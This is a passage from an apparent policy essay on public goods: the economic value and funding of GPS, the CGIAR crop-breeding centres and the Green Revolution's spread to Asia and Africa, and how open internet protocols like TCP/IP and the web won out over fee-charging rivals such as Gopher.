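O'Connor and colleagues recommend treating the total as a rough order of magnitude, and give a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. Half of the total comes from telecommunications, where they estimated how much customers would pay for the faster wireless service that GPS timing made possible. Other methods give far smaller figures for timing. *The Economic Value of GPS* (Leveson, 2015) put the benefits of GPS in 2013 alone at $37 billion to $75 billion, but valued timing at only $25 million to $75 million, roughly what it would cost to supply exact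 time another way. Leveson called this a minimum. The RTI method probably overestimates the value of timing, because customers were also paying for what phones, masts and software did. Both the RTI study and its journal version, *The Economic Benefits of Global Positioning Systems (GPS)* (O'Connor, 2025), which covers the same years, leave out benefits to the military and to other countries.

About 90 percent of the $1.4 trillion in benefits has come since 2010, although surveyors and others were already using GPS in the 1980s. Most people got GPS only after cheap chips, smartphones and fast wireless networks became available. This fits Comin and Mestieri's finding that a technology can arrive long before people use it much.

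Taxpayers have paid roughly $1.3 billion a year since 2010 to develop, buy and run GPS, or about $4 per American. O'Connor and Gallaher (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, a briefing on the study, compared the benefits since 2010 with this spending and got a ratio of 100 to 1. They offered the ratio for discussion only, because spending on satellite navigation goes back to 1958 and nobody has a full account of it. When they assumed the same yearly spending back to 1984, the ratio fell to 10 to 1. That would still be a very good return, even if the telecommunications benefits were much smaller than estimated.

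The study also estimated that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, considers this far too low. It is less than 2 percent of daily output, and delivery fleets, survey crews and ride-hailing firms have organised their work around the signal. Shipping would lose the most, $10.4 billion of the $30.3 billion total, even though it had gained almost nothing from GPS compared with Loran. The government switched Loran off because GPS had replaced it, so ships now have much less to fall back on.

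### Depending on one country's military

Foreign governments also risked the United States deliberately withholding the signal. Pace and colleagues thought in 1995 that a rival system was unlikely as long as GPS stayed free and reliable. They were right about companies, but governments built three rival systems. Russia was then completing GLONASS, which it had inherited from the Soviet Union, though hardly anyone abroad bought receivers for it. The European Union's Galileo, which is under civilian control, began public services in 2016. China's BeiDou began as a regional system, and its worldwide version was finished in 2020.

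Pace and colleagues at RAND distinguished countries that go into space for profit from those that go for autonomy. A free American signal removes only the profit motive, which helps to explain why other countries built their own systems. Those systems also offer free civilian signals, and the United States chose to work with them. The *National Space Policy* (2010) directed the government to encourage foreign systems to be compatible with GPS. Many ordinary phones now use several systems at once, so users everywhere have a free partial backup because other countries wanted independence.

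That backup helps less against jamming. The signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, and the four systems use the same or neighbouring frequencies, so a single transmitter can drown out all of them. The International Civil Aviation Organization counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 through September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). Interference disrupted Dutch aviation on 9 November 2026, and RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) attributes it to a probable Russian ship. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio in Finland and land from another direction. A Danish naval officer attributed the jamming over Stockholm mostly to Russia, and an analyst traced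 it to a ship in the Baltic that had turned off its tracker.

GPS stays free only while Congress keeps paying for it, and users abroad have no vote on its budget. The Pentagon's request for satellite navigation and timing in the 2027 fiscal year is flat at $1.3 billion, according to Janes, including nearly $680 million for two next-generation GPS IIIF satellites. Defense Daily's *$528 Million For Two More GPS IIIFs* reports that congressional negotiators agreed on $528 million for two such satellites for 2026 and pressed the Air Force to commit to the programme every year.

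The ground equipment is in worse shape. In April 2026 the Pentagon cancelled a new control system that had cost about $6.27 billion, nearly five times the current annual navigation budget. The U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation* attributes the cancellation to extensive problems found in testing, and Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program* reports that the older system it was meant to replace still commands the satellites. The Space Force also left a cheaper defence against jamming out of its 2026 budget request. About 20 small satellites, at $50 million to $80 million each, would have repeated the main GPS signals (SatNews, 2026). Congress responded by putting money for more resilient navigation into draft legislation.

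## How did publicly bred crops reach poor farmers, and why later in Africa?

Unlike GPS receivers, new crop varieties have to be adapted to the local climate, soil, pests and tastes before farmers will want them. The international research centres that now make up CGIAR bred plants that many countries could use, and national programmes did much of the work of adapting them. Where a country already had such a programme, along with irrigation and fertiliser, many poor farmers switched to the new varieties within a few years, but in much of Africa the switch came decades later.

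### From the research station to the field

The work began with wheat in Mexico. In 1940 the Mexican and American governments asked the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, to support research on basic food crops, and the American scientist Norman Borlaug later led its work on wheat. *Crop Improvement in the CGIAR as a Global Success Story*, which draws on Byerlee and Dubin's decades of involvement with the wheat programme, describes how Borlaug grew two generations a year, one in the central highlands and one in the irrigated valleys of the north-west. This halved the time needed to breed a variety, and he kept only plants that did well in both of these very different places.

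In the mid-1950s the programme added genes for short stems from a Japanese wheat variety. Tall traditional wheat and rice tend to fall over when farmers give them a lot of fertiliser, because the heads grow too heavy for the stalks. Short plants stay upright and put more of their energy into grain.

The Rockefeller and Ford Foundations applied the same approach to rice in 1960, when they founded the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines. The Mexican programme became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) in 1966, and centres for tropical crops in Colombia and Nigeria followed a year later. The foundations could not afford many more. In 1971 the World Bank led the creation of CGIAR, then called the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research. Through it, 17 governments, international organisations and foundations agreed to fund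 the centres together, while each centre kept its own board.

Pingali (2012), in *Green Revolution*, argues that donors had to fund the research because no private firm or single government stood to gain enough from it. The donors also had political motives. The United States supported rice research while it was being drawn into a war in Indochina and feared peasant revolutions elsewhere (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender 2021, *Two Blades of Grass*). William Gaud, head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), coined the phrase "Green Revolution" to contrast the new harvests with a Soviet-style red revolution.

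IR8, the first of IRRI's rices to spread widely, came from a cross that IRRI's breeders made in 1962 between a tall Indonesian rice and a dwarf one from Taiwan. Rice normally pollinates itself, so to make a cross a breeder has to remove the male parts of a flower with tweezers and add pollen from another plant. The offspring vary a great deal, and breeders must select through five or six generations before the plants are uniform enough for farmers (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender 2018, an earlier version of *Two Blades of Grass*). IRRI's scale also helped. It averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early years, whereas India's whole national rice programme made a few dozen a year around 1960.

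IRRI released IR8 in 1966 and gave the seed away. National programmes tested it, multiplied it and passed it to farmers, and government extension staff advised farmers on new methods. Farmers could save part of the harvest to sow again, because a self-pollinating plant produces seed much like itself. Pingali grew up in a village in eastern India that planted IR8. He credits its harvests with paying for his schooling, according to *Food security experts review mixed outcomes of the Green Revolution*, from Stanford's Center on Food Security and the Environment.

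IR8 had chalky grains that many people disliked, and pests attacked it, but other breeders could use it as a parent without asking permission. South Korean scientists working with IRRI crossed it with rices from Japan and Taiwan to make Tongil, which could tolerate a cooler climate. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* reports that high-yielding varieties eventually covered more than 85 percent of Indonesia's wet-rice land.

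Breeders exchanged germplasm, the seeds and other plant material from which they make new varieties, through international nurseries. A nursery was a standard set of seed samples that a centre posted to cooperating scientists, who planted it, recorded yield, height, disease and weather, and sent back the results. The centre analysed and published the data and used it to choose the next crosses, so a full cycle took four years. CIMMYT paid for the crossing and postage, and the cooperators paid for the growing. From 1994 to 2000, CIMMYT sent 1.2 million samples to more than 100 countries. It received usable data from about half of the nurseries.

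Among the cooperators, small national programmes usually picked the best line from the seed and released it directly, while larger ones crossed it with their own varieties. About half of the bread wheats that developing countries released in the 1980s came straight from CIMMYT crosses, and another 30 percent had a CIMMYT parent. Each country gave the varieties its own names, which made them feel less foreign. CIMMYT also trained more than 1,360 people from 90 countries, mostly in six-month field courses. Local adaptation was therefore a separate stage with its own staff and budgets, and an international body for AI would probably need a similar stage.

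Farmers did much of the final distribution themselves. In Pakistan in the 1980s, about half of them first got a new wheat variety from another farmer, and most of the rest bought it from a public seed company. Earlier, during the Green Revolution, half of Pakistan's wheat farmers adopted the new varieties within six years. India's wheat production rose 121 percent between 1966 and 1971 and Pakistan's rose 65 percent, though part of India's rise was probably recovery from the severe drought of the mid-1960s.

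Hybrid maize is harder to share. It loses much of its vigour when farmers resow it, so they have to buy new seed each year. Companies could also keep the parent plants secret, and by 1950 private firms dominated hybrid seed in rich countries.

### What the new varieties were worth

Countries that took up new seed quickly may also have had better roads and governments, so they might have grown faster anyway. To avoid this problem, Gollin and colleagues used the year in which a centre first released a high-yielding variety of each crop, which no single country controlled. They studied 90 developing countries from 1945 to 2010, comparing 16 improved crops with nine minor ones, such as quinoa and taro, that breeders had largely ignored. They compared crops within the same country and year, so anything that affected all of a country's crops equally, such as a change of government, could not explain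 the difference.

Before the release dates, yields of the improved crops followed the same trend as the others. Ten years after release they were 9 percent ahead, and after 40 years they were 75 percent ahead. Gollin and colleagues then estimated how much each country gained from its mix of crops:

predicted yield ÷ yield without the new varieties = Σₖ sₖ × exp(αₖ × Tₖ)

Here sₖ is crop k's share of the country's food output in the early 1960s, Tₖ is the number of years since the first high-yielding variety of that crop, and αₖ is the extra growth in yield per year. The average αₖ was 0.013 for cereals, 0.009 for roots and tubers, and 0.007 for beans and other pulses. The first high-yielding variety of wheat reached the developing world in 1965, and the first of cassava in 1984. By 2010, yields would have risen about 80 percent in a country that grew only wheat and about 26 percent in one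 that grew only cassava. The average country's yields rose 44 percent.

To estimate how higher yields affected income, Gollin and colleagues asked whether the countries that gained most also grew faster, giving more weight to those where more people farmed. They estimated that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have cut the developing world's GDP per head in 2010 by 17 percent, or $1,273. In today's least developed countries, the loss would have been $392 per head. Higher yields let people leave farming for more productive work. Families also had fewer children, and the resulting rise in the working-age share of the population accounts for about a fifth of the effect.

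The 44 percent is better supported than the 17 percent. Many of the most exposed countries are in Asia, and some, such as South Korea, also industrialised quickly after 1965 for reasons that had little to do with seed. Gollin and colleagues found no significant difference in growth before 1965, but growth could still have diverged later for unrelated reasons. The ten-year delay is their own judgement of the least time other breeders would have needed. They also leave out effects through world trade, gains in health and damage to the environment. Gollin served on CGIAR's impact-assessment panel while the early drafts were being prepared. Still, they put the cumulative loss from a ten-year delay at $83 trillion, so the benefit would be very large even if that estimate were many times too high.

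Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), in *The Magic of CGIAR Research*, compared the benefits with the cost, which came to about $60 billion in present value over five decades. They used three methods:

- They collected earlier studies of the returns to CGIAR research and found a median of about $10 in benefits for every dollar spent.
- They added up the benefits of nine successful crop-breeding projects, which came to $1,783 billion, and credited CGIAR with a quarter of them. That is 7.5 times the cost of everything CGIAR did, or 10 times the cost of the centres involved.
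- They credited public research with half of the growth in farm productivity in developing countries. This also gave about 10 to 1, for CGIAR and national programmes combined.

The quarter and the half are assumptions, because nobody can cleanly divide the credit between an international centre and the national programme that finished its work. The conclusion does not depend on them much, since by the second method CGIAR would have repaid its whole cost even with only a thirtieth of the credit. An advocacy group for farm research commissioned the work. Alston and colleagues did not measure who received the gains, but they argue that most went to poor people, because poor people grow and eat most of the staple crops concerned.

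A later study, summarised in CGIAR's *New report* (2024), covers pest control and land management as well as seed from 1961 to 2020. It found that farmers in at least 92 countries used CGIAR-related technologies on at least 221 million hectares by 2020. The total gain was $1,334 billion, and benefits are now about $47 billion a year. The researchers used farm surveys, seed sales and DNA tests of plants in farmers' fields, which can identify varieties that farmers can't name. But "CGIAR-related" includes varieties that national programmes and companies developed further, so these figures include the results of their work as well as CGIAR's.

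### Why Africa came later

Pingali reports that by 1998 farmers had planted modern varieties on 82 percent of the crop area in Asia but only 27 percent in Africa. The table lists the release dates that Gollin and colleagues compiled alongside Pingali's figures for sub-Saharan Africa.

| Crop | First high-yielding variety from an international centre | Share of the crop's area in sub-Saharan Africa under improved varieties, 2005 |
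|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1965 | 70% |
| Maize | 1966 | 45% |
| Rice | 1966 | 26% |
| Sorghum | 1983 | 15% |
| Cassava | 1984 | 19% |

The delay was partly due to a lack of earlier research on some African staples. Scientists in rich countries had been improving wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the centres could start from excellent plants. Hardly anyone had done the same for cassava, sorghum or millet, on which many Africans depend. Colonial governments had funded research on crops, such as sugar, that they wanted for industry or for consumers at home. The Nigerian centre began cassava research in 1967, but farmers saw little effect before the 1980s.

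Late release does not fully explain the slow spread in Africa, because maize and rice arrived at almost the same time as wheat and still spread slowly there. Mexican wheat suited the irrigated plains of India and Pakistan because breeders had selected it partly in irrigated valleys, and Asian governments had already spent heavily on irrigation. Most African farmers relied on rain and grew many different crops under varied conditions, so no single variety could spread as far. Fertiliser also costs more where roads are bad, and short-stemmed plants lose much of their advantage without it.

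Adaptation to African conditions was also weak. Pingali notes that CIMMYT's first maize programme devoted to Africa began only in the late 1980s. National programmes had to do the rest, but they often lacked steady funding, and free seed was of limited use to countries that could not afford to test and multiply it. Alston and colleagues found that a third of African programmes spent less in 2015 than in 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

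Africa has since caught up in part. *Impact of CGIAR maize germplasm in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Krishna, Lantican and colleagues, 2022) covers 18 countries where breeders released 1,345 maize varieties between 1995 and 2015. About 60 percent had known CGIAR parentage. By 2015 farmers grew these new CGIAR-related varieties on 34 percent of the maize area, and older ones on another 13 percent. Krishna and colleagues valued the new varieties' extra yield in 2015 at $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion, and credited a third of it to CGIAR's funders. Bean varieties from the Colombian centre reached five million households in five countries of eastern and southern Africa.

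The maize figures are rough because companies often keep a variety's parentage secret and few governments track what farmers sow. Krishna and colleagues therefore relied partly on experts' estimates. They then assumed that each variety's use rose steadily to the level observed, stayed there for five years and fell to zero over the next five. Adoption also hasn't raised African yields to Asian levels. Ethiopia had the highest average yield of the 18 countries in 2015, at 3.7 tonnes of maize per hectare, compared with a world average of 5.5. Zimbabwe's was 0.6. The area under maize grew from 17 million to 28 million hectares in 20 years, so much of Africa's extra maize came from planting more land.

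### Inequality and environmental damage

Critics say the Green Revolution mainly helped farmers who were already better off. *Generating toxic landscapes*, a study of cotton farmers in southern India, repeats the charge that large farmers gained most because they had money for inputs, better information and state support. Pingali accepts much of this criticism. The poorest rain-fed parts of South Asia benefited last, tenants with insecure tenure often missed out, and extension workers mostly taught men. Women farm as efficiently as men when they have the same land and inputs, but have more trouble getting them.

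The main reply is that cheaper food helps even people who never plant the new seed. Poor families spend a larger share of their income on food, so they gain more when its price falls. In a ten-year study in southern India, the energy and protein that farmers and landless workers ate rose substantially, and the new rice accounted for about a third of the increase. But farmers who could not adopt the new seed had to sell their harvests of older varieties at the new, lower price, and CGIAR acknowledges in its own summary that they may have lost income.

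Some of the gains in calories came with poorer nutrition. *Hidden Hunger in the Age of Abundance* reports that high-yielding wheat and rice contain less of some essential vitamins and minerals than traditional varieties. Farmers in India also grew fewer pulses as governments subsidised cereals, and pulses became more expensive. But in Bangladesh, falling rice prices in the 1990s let families spend more on other foods, and their children's nutrition improved. Breeders have since developed more nutritious staple crops, such as sweet potatoes rich in vitamin A.

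The environmental criticism is more serious. *Impacts of Agriculture on the Environment and Soil Microbial Biodiversity* links the Green Revolution's fertilisers, pesticides, machinery and irrigation to polluted water, salty soils, greenhouse gases and lost species. Pingali blames government policies more than the seed. Governments subsidised fertiliser, pesticide and water, so farmers used too much of them, and when Indonesia ended its pesticide subsidies, insecticide use dropped sharply. This defence is only partly convincing, because breeders had designed the first varieties to respond well to heavy fertiliser use, so governments that wanted quick harvests had good reason to subsidise it. But Gollin and colleagues found that the Green Revolution also spared land, because higher yields meant farmers needed less cropland than they otherwise would have.

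### How free exchange became a contract

Until the early 1990s, scientists exchanged seed on trust, with the understanding that they were all trying to grow more food. A 1983 international agreement described the seed samples that public genebanks store for breeders as a common heritage of mankind. Three changes then undermined this system.

Plant breeding in rich countries became a private business. Older plant variety rights stop competitors from selling a protected variety but let them breed from it, while patents can prevent both. From the 1980s, American companies patented more and more plants, genes and laboratory methods. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement then required member countries to protect plant varieties in some form. Developing countries objected that foreign firms could take their plants for free and sell back protected products. The Convention on Biological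 Diversity, which came into force in 1993, gave each state sovereignty over its own genetic resources, and some countries, including Peru and India, used it to restrict exports of those resources.

Patents made permission harder to get. Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, involved up to 71 patents held by 31 organisations. It took negotiation to get the owners to let farmers in developing countries use it free if they earned less than $10,000 a year. Byerlee and Dubin also point out that a patent applies only where its owner has registered it, and companies rarely register patents in the poorest countries.

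The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty) rebuilt part of the old system. Member countries put seed into a shared pool, and anyone who takes some signs the same contract, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement, instead of negotiating separately with each country. CGIAR centres have used this contract since January 2007. Recipients may breed with the seed, sell the result and protect new varieties, but they may not claim rights over the original material. Those who restrict others from breeding with the new product must pay part of the proceeds into an international fund for conserving crop diversity. The pool leaves out several important crops, including soya and groundnuts, and covers only food and farming uses.

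Under CGIAR's own rules, its centres have treated their research as an international public good since 2012, but they may grant a company exclusive rights, limited in time and territory, if that is necessary to get a product to farmers. All 15 centres signed a policy on open publication and data in 2013, according to CGIAR's *Open access*. Exclusive rights can make sense for hybrid maize whose seed no firm would otherwise produce and sell, though they move CGIAR closer to the arrangements it was meant to replace.

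The new laws probably harmed the exchange less than the loss of funding did. CIMMYT's shipments of wheat nurseries fell sharply after 1988, several years before either international agreement, and Byerlee and Dubin attribute the fall to funding. CIMMYT's wheat budget halved in real terms between 1980 and 2002.

### Who keeps paying

Plant breeding never ends because diseases evolve. About half of the international wheat breeding effort goes into disease resistance. The wheats bred against stem rust, the fungus that Borlaug first fought in Mexico, held it off for more than 50 years. Donors get little credit for keeping a disease away, and funding for the work declined. A new strain called Ug99 overcame the wheats' resistance.

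Donors have also attached more conditions to their money. The unrestricted share of CGIAR's funding fell from over 80 percent in 1990 to about 45 percent by 2006. CGIAR's budget was roughly $1 billion in 2024, and Fowler and Coffey (2026) report in *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* that only about a third of the money now goes to the network as a whole or to its established programmes. They want donors to give at least 75 percent as general support. Fowler and Coffey are long-standing supporters of CGIAR, but they also blame it for taking on too many goals and running an expensive headquarters.

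Rice breeders in Latin America pay for their work another way, through a regional fund whose members own, manage and finance the breeding programme. Byerlee and Dubin doubt that this would work for crops that poor farmers grow mainly to eat, because those crops bring in little revenue to pay the members' subscriptions.

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, which had been spending about $150 million a year on agricultural science at universities, companies and international centres. CIMMYT's director put the resulting budget gap at $60 million, according to the Pulitzer Center's *For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026). *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (Alcorn, 2026) reports that other donors were also cutting back, and that CIMMYT lost roughly 40 percent of its budget in all. CGIAR hoped to raise $370 million in pooled funds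 for 2025, but its baseline budget for 2026 has only $221.1 million. CGIAR protected funding for its genebanks, which hold the world's largest public collections of crop seed.

Chinese scientists and officials visited CIMMYT more often in 2025, and Mexican officials said they worried that China might ask the center to move in return for support. The State Department then promised CIMMYT a one-time payment of $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence. In January 2026 congressional negotiators agreed on $175 million for agricultural research, although the administration had not released money that Congress had approved for the university laboratories. Pardey expects the cuts to affect harvests in the 2030s and 2040s, because new varieties take that long to reach farmers.

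## Why could anyone build on the internet's protocols, and who gained?

A protocol is a set of rules by which machines exchange messages, including how to address a message, what form it takes, and what to do if part of it goes missing. Unlike a new wheat variety, which is useful to the first farmer who plants it, a protocol is useless until at least two people adopt it. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each computer an address and passes small packets of data from network to network towards that address. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) resends lost packets and puts all the packets back in order. Engineers call the pair TCP/IP. Neither depends on what the packets contain, so people could later add the web, phone calls and video without asking anyone to change the network.

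In a network of n people, n(n − 1)/2 pairs can reach each other. A thousand people on one network make 499,500 pairs. If they split between two incompatible networks of 500, only 249,500 pairs can still communicate, and if a fee drives half of them away, 124,750 pairs are left. The formula exaggerates the loss, since most pairs have nothing to say to each other, but everyone who stays away still makes the network a little less useful to those who joined. A fee for using a protocol therefore hurts the people who pay it as well as those who can't, whereas the $20 price in the hypothetical vaccine example hurt only the people who could not pay.

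### How TCP/IP became the common standard

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the American military, began running a network called the ARPANET in 1969. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP while working on a government grant, as Scientific American's *Yes, Government Researchers Really Did Invent the Internet* points out, and published the design in 1974. The network's engineers also published their specifications in a series of memos called Requests for Comments, which anyone could read and copy for free.

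To use a published protocol, people needed software that implemented it. Each ARPANET site had written its own version of the first protocol, and the results were bad enough that nobody wanted to repeat them. So in 1981 DARPA awarded seven contracts to write TCP/IP for the main types of computer, according to History of Computer Communications' *TCP/IP and XNS 1981*. The contract for Unix, an operating system popular in universities, went to the engineering firm BBN. BBN passed its code to Bill Joy at the University of California, Berkeley, and Berkeley included TCP/IP in the version of Unix it distributed to other universities from 1983. In 1989 Berkeley released the networking code separately, under a licence that let anyone copy, change or sell it.

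Many ARPANET sites were in no hurry to convert to TCP/IP, so in mid-1982 Cerf and his colleagues switched off the old protocol for a day, and only sites with TCP/IP could communicate. They did it again for two days in the autumn. Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol* reports that the full switchover on 1 January 1983 went fairly smoothly. Openness alone would probably not have made sites convert so quickly. It helped that one funder controlled the network and could require them to.

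The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American university research, then built a larger network, NSFNET, that also ran on TCP/IP. By 1992 it connected more than 6,000 smaller networks, a third of them outside the United States, according to Living Internet's *Merit's History*. According to NANOG's *Historical Traffic stats show the transition is really happening!* (1995), Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities that ran the backbone, counted 85 million packets in January 1988 and 45 billion in January 1994.

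Since 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has maintained the protocols. Anyone can join its mailing lists and argue about a draft. The IETF has no formal members and takes no votes, and a working group adopts a proposal when its chair judges that there is "rough consensus". For many years a specification could advance past the first stage only after at least two independently written programs had used it to work together. This rule made it hard for a company to push through a standard that only its own product could follow.

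TCP/IP had well-funded rivals. Xerox brought its own network protocols to market in November 1980, when engineers had written only prototype code for TCP/IP. Governments in Europe and the United States backed OSI, a set of protocols from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy OSI products. But ISO charged for copies of its standards, and companies were slow to build working products from them. By then anyone could get the TCP/IP specifications free and run code that thousands of sites had already tested.

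### Gopher's fees and CERN's release

Two systems for finding documents over the internet competed in the early 1990s, and their owners made opposite choices about fees within about ten weeks of each other. A small team at the University of Minnesota released Gopher in April 1991, having kept working on it after their superiors told them to stop (Fortune, 2016). Gopher users chose items from menus, and each item opened another menu or a document, which might be on a computer in another country. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Web put links inside documents, so any page could lead to any other.

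Gopher was well ahead of the web at first. In May 1993 the University of Minnesota's *Computer and Information Services Newsletter* (1993) reported more than 1,250 Gopher servers (computers that supply documents on request). A month later, Berners-Lee (1993) wrote in *Latest NSFnet trends* that he knew of about 75 registered web servers. But the Gopher team had no budget, according to *The U's Gopher system was the early way around the Net*, and in February the university had announced that it would charge for some commercial uses.

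The charges for Gopher were narrower than people remember. Mark McCahill, who led the team, explained them in *gopher licensing*, a discussion that Johnson (1993) started. He said the university wanted revenue only from commercial use of code it had written. Universities could use that code free, and anyone who wrote a Gopher program from scratch owed nothing. "We own the stuff we wrote... you own the stuff you wrote," he said. Several people in the discussion called this reasonable.

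Uncertainty about the terms did much of the damage. Before McCahill's explanation, his colleague Paul Lindner admitted that no lawyer had really looked at them. Users asked whether a publisher's free catalogue counted as commercial, and whether a consultant could charge a university for installing Gopher. Edward Vielmetti, whose company sold internet services, wondered if he would have to buy back code he had contributed. In September McCahill was still correcting a magazine that had the rules wrong (McCahill, 1993, *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD*).

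In March, users learned the actual price. John Franks, a mathematician who had hoped that Gopher would become the standard way to read academic journals, complained in *FYI* (1993) that scholarly journals could not afford 7.5 percent of their gross receipts plus $5,000 a year. He called the decision a golden opportunity for the web, though two weeks earlier he had thought McCahill's position very reasonable. Lindner had told the same group that greed would kill Gopher.

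Berners-Lee was already asking CERN to make the web software open. iRights.info's *The World Wide Web* reports that he had considered the GNU licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code on the same terms. CERN worried that large computer companies would ignore the web if using it carried any legal risk. The History of the Web's *The web's most important decision* reports that after the Gopher announcement, Berners-Lee asked for a release with no conditions. IBM had meanwhile said it would not support any protocol with restrictive licensing.

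On 30 April 1993 CERN released into the public domain a simple browser, a server, and a library of code that others could use to build their own. CERN's *Licensing the Web* reproduces the statement, in which the laboratory "relinquishes all intellectual property rights to this code". CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to CERN's founding convention of 1953, which required it to make its results generally available. CERN also had little reason to charge, because its member governments had already paid for the work, as American donors had for Salk's vaccine, and software was far from its main business. The Gopher team had no such backing and was looking for a way to pay its own costs.

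When CERN released a new version of its server in November 1994, it kept the copyright instead of putting the software in the public domain, where a company could take it, make small changes and claim rights over the result. CERN gave everyone a permanent, royalty-free licence to use, change and distribute the software, provided they credited CERN. It could not withdraw the 1993 version, just as the developer of an open-weight AI model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

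### Whether the fees killed Gopher

Berners-Lee later blamed the university's licensing more than any weakness in Gopher's design, in a passage of his book that VDict (2001) quotes. He is not a neutral judge, but many people who used both systems agree with him. The counts in the table come mostly from traffic on the NSFNET backbone.

| Date | Gopher | Web |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 1993 | more than 1,250 servers | about 75 registered servers |
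| July 1993 | 11th by packets, about 1.2% of traffic | 21st by packets, about 0.3% of traffic |
| Late 1993 | still ahead | more than 500 known servers, about 1% of internet traffic |
| April 1994 | overtaken | ahead for the first time |
| September 1994 | still growing steadily | 5th by packets, doubling every four months |

Wiggins (1993) compiled the July figures and warned in *PS chart* that they were samples from one American network. Web browsers could also read Gopher servers, so some of the traffic counted as Gopher came from people who had already switched to a browser. Sanders (1994) plotted the later figures in *WWW packet count info and history*.

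Gopher's traffic was still rising 19 months after the university announced its fees, so the fees did not drive readers away in large numbers. The web grew faster, and its share of traffic had already doubled in the first months of 1993. One likely reason is Mosaic, a browser from the University of Illinois that could show pictures and text on the same page. Roselli notes in *WWW Project Turns 30* that Mosaic's first full version came out eight days before CERN's release. The two came so close together that their effects cannot be separated. Mosaic users could also keep reading their Gopher menus, so they lost almost nothing by switching.

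Gopher had technical limits too. It identified each kind of file by a single character and opened a new connection for every item. As modems got faster, its plain text looked dull beside web pages. Fortune lists faster modems and better browsers among the reasons for its decline, and adds that the university moved the team to another project in 1995.

The University of Illinois also charged for commercial use of Mosaic, which complicates the simple version of the story. This did little harm to the web, because CERN had settled any doubt that others could use the web's underlying code, and companies that disliked the Illinois terms could write their own browsers, as Netscape did in 1994. The Gopher rules allowed independent programs too, but one small team both owned the most widely used server code and was designing the next version of the protocol, Gopher+. Vielmetti hesitated to build on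 Gopher+ for that reason, and Franks predicted that new servers would be incompatible with it.

The fees probably drove away programmers and companies that might have improved Gopher, rather than its existing readers. Roselli, who used Gopher at the time, thinks the web would have won anyway and that the fees hastened Gopher's end, which seems about right. The case is still good evidence that a small fee with vague limits can discourage people from building on a protocol, even when most of them would never have had to pay it.

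### Keeping patents out of the web's standards

CERN gave up its own rights, but it could not stop companies from patenting techniques that every browser would need. Berners-Lee left CERN in 1994 to found the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's standards and whose members include many large technology firms. InternetNews' *The Royalty-Frees Have It at W3C* describes months of bitter argument over whether those firms could charge for patents used in a standard.

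Since May 2003, W3C has required anyone who helps develop a standard to agree to license its essential patents royalty-free. These are the patents that would otherwise block other people's products from working with the standard. A participant can exclude a particular patent by naming it explicitly under certain conditions (announcement reproduced in Cover Pages, 2003). Under its current policy, W3C will not approve a standard if it knows of an essential patent that is not available royalty-free.

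The policy binds only participants, so an outside company can still demand payment. When W3C learns of a patent that may not be available free, it can appoint an advisory group to decide what to do. It did this in September 2025 for a protocol that would let a phone or laptop show a video on another screen. CADE's *W3C clears path for continued work on Open Screen Application Protocol* reports that the group recommended continuing. The IETF is less strict. Its participants must disclose relevant patents, but working groups may adopt a technology that requires a paid licence. Both arrangements deal with patents before a standard spreads, when the designers can still choose another method. The developers of Golden Rice, by contrast, had to negotiate after they had made the plant.

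### Public money and private investment

ARPA paid for TCP/IP, and European governments paid for CERN. The NSF spent about $200 million on NSFNET between 1986 and 1995 and also supported the Mosaic browser. This history can make the internet look like a straightforward success for public funding, but Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, disputes part of that story in *How the Internet Became Commercial*.

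In *The Internet as Collective Invention*, Langlois (2015) reports that Greenstein credits the government with many separate influences on the technology but denies that they amounted to an industrial policy. Langlois compares the internet's development to what economic historians call collective invention, in which many firms and researchers improve a technology by sharing what they learn.

*The History of the Internet* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2005) describes the ARPANET as one of many early networks, both private and public. Airlines, for example, built computerised reservation systems in the 1960s. *Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), written by people who designed the internet, describes government, industry and universities as partners.

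Greenstein's account is strongest on how the internet reached ordinary households. The NSF did not allow purely commercial traffic on its backbone, so companies such as UUNET and PSINet built their own networks and began exchanging traffic with each other in 1991. The NSF then planned to stop running the backbone and supported new exchange points where commercial networks could connect. Traffic began moving to these points in December 1994. NANOG (1995) warned the remaining users that their connections to the backbone would end on 30 April 1995.

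In the 1990s, starting an internet access company in the United States was fairly cheap. A company needed modems, phone lines, a connection to a larger network and software that was mostly free. Customers dialled in over the phone network, where a local call often cost nothing extra, and federal rules let access providers rent lines as ordinary business customers. Thousands of providers opened and competed on price and service. According to Reason, firms invested heavily in equipment and cables as customers wanted more speed, and modem speeds rose from 2.4 to 56 kilobits per second before broadband replaced modems.

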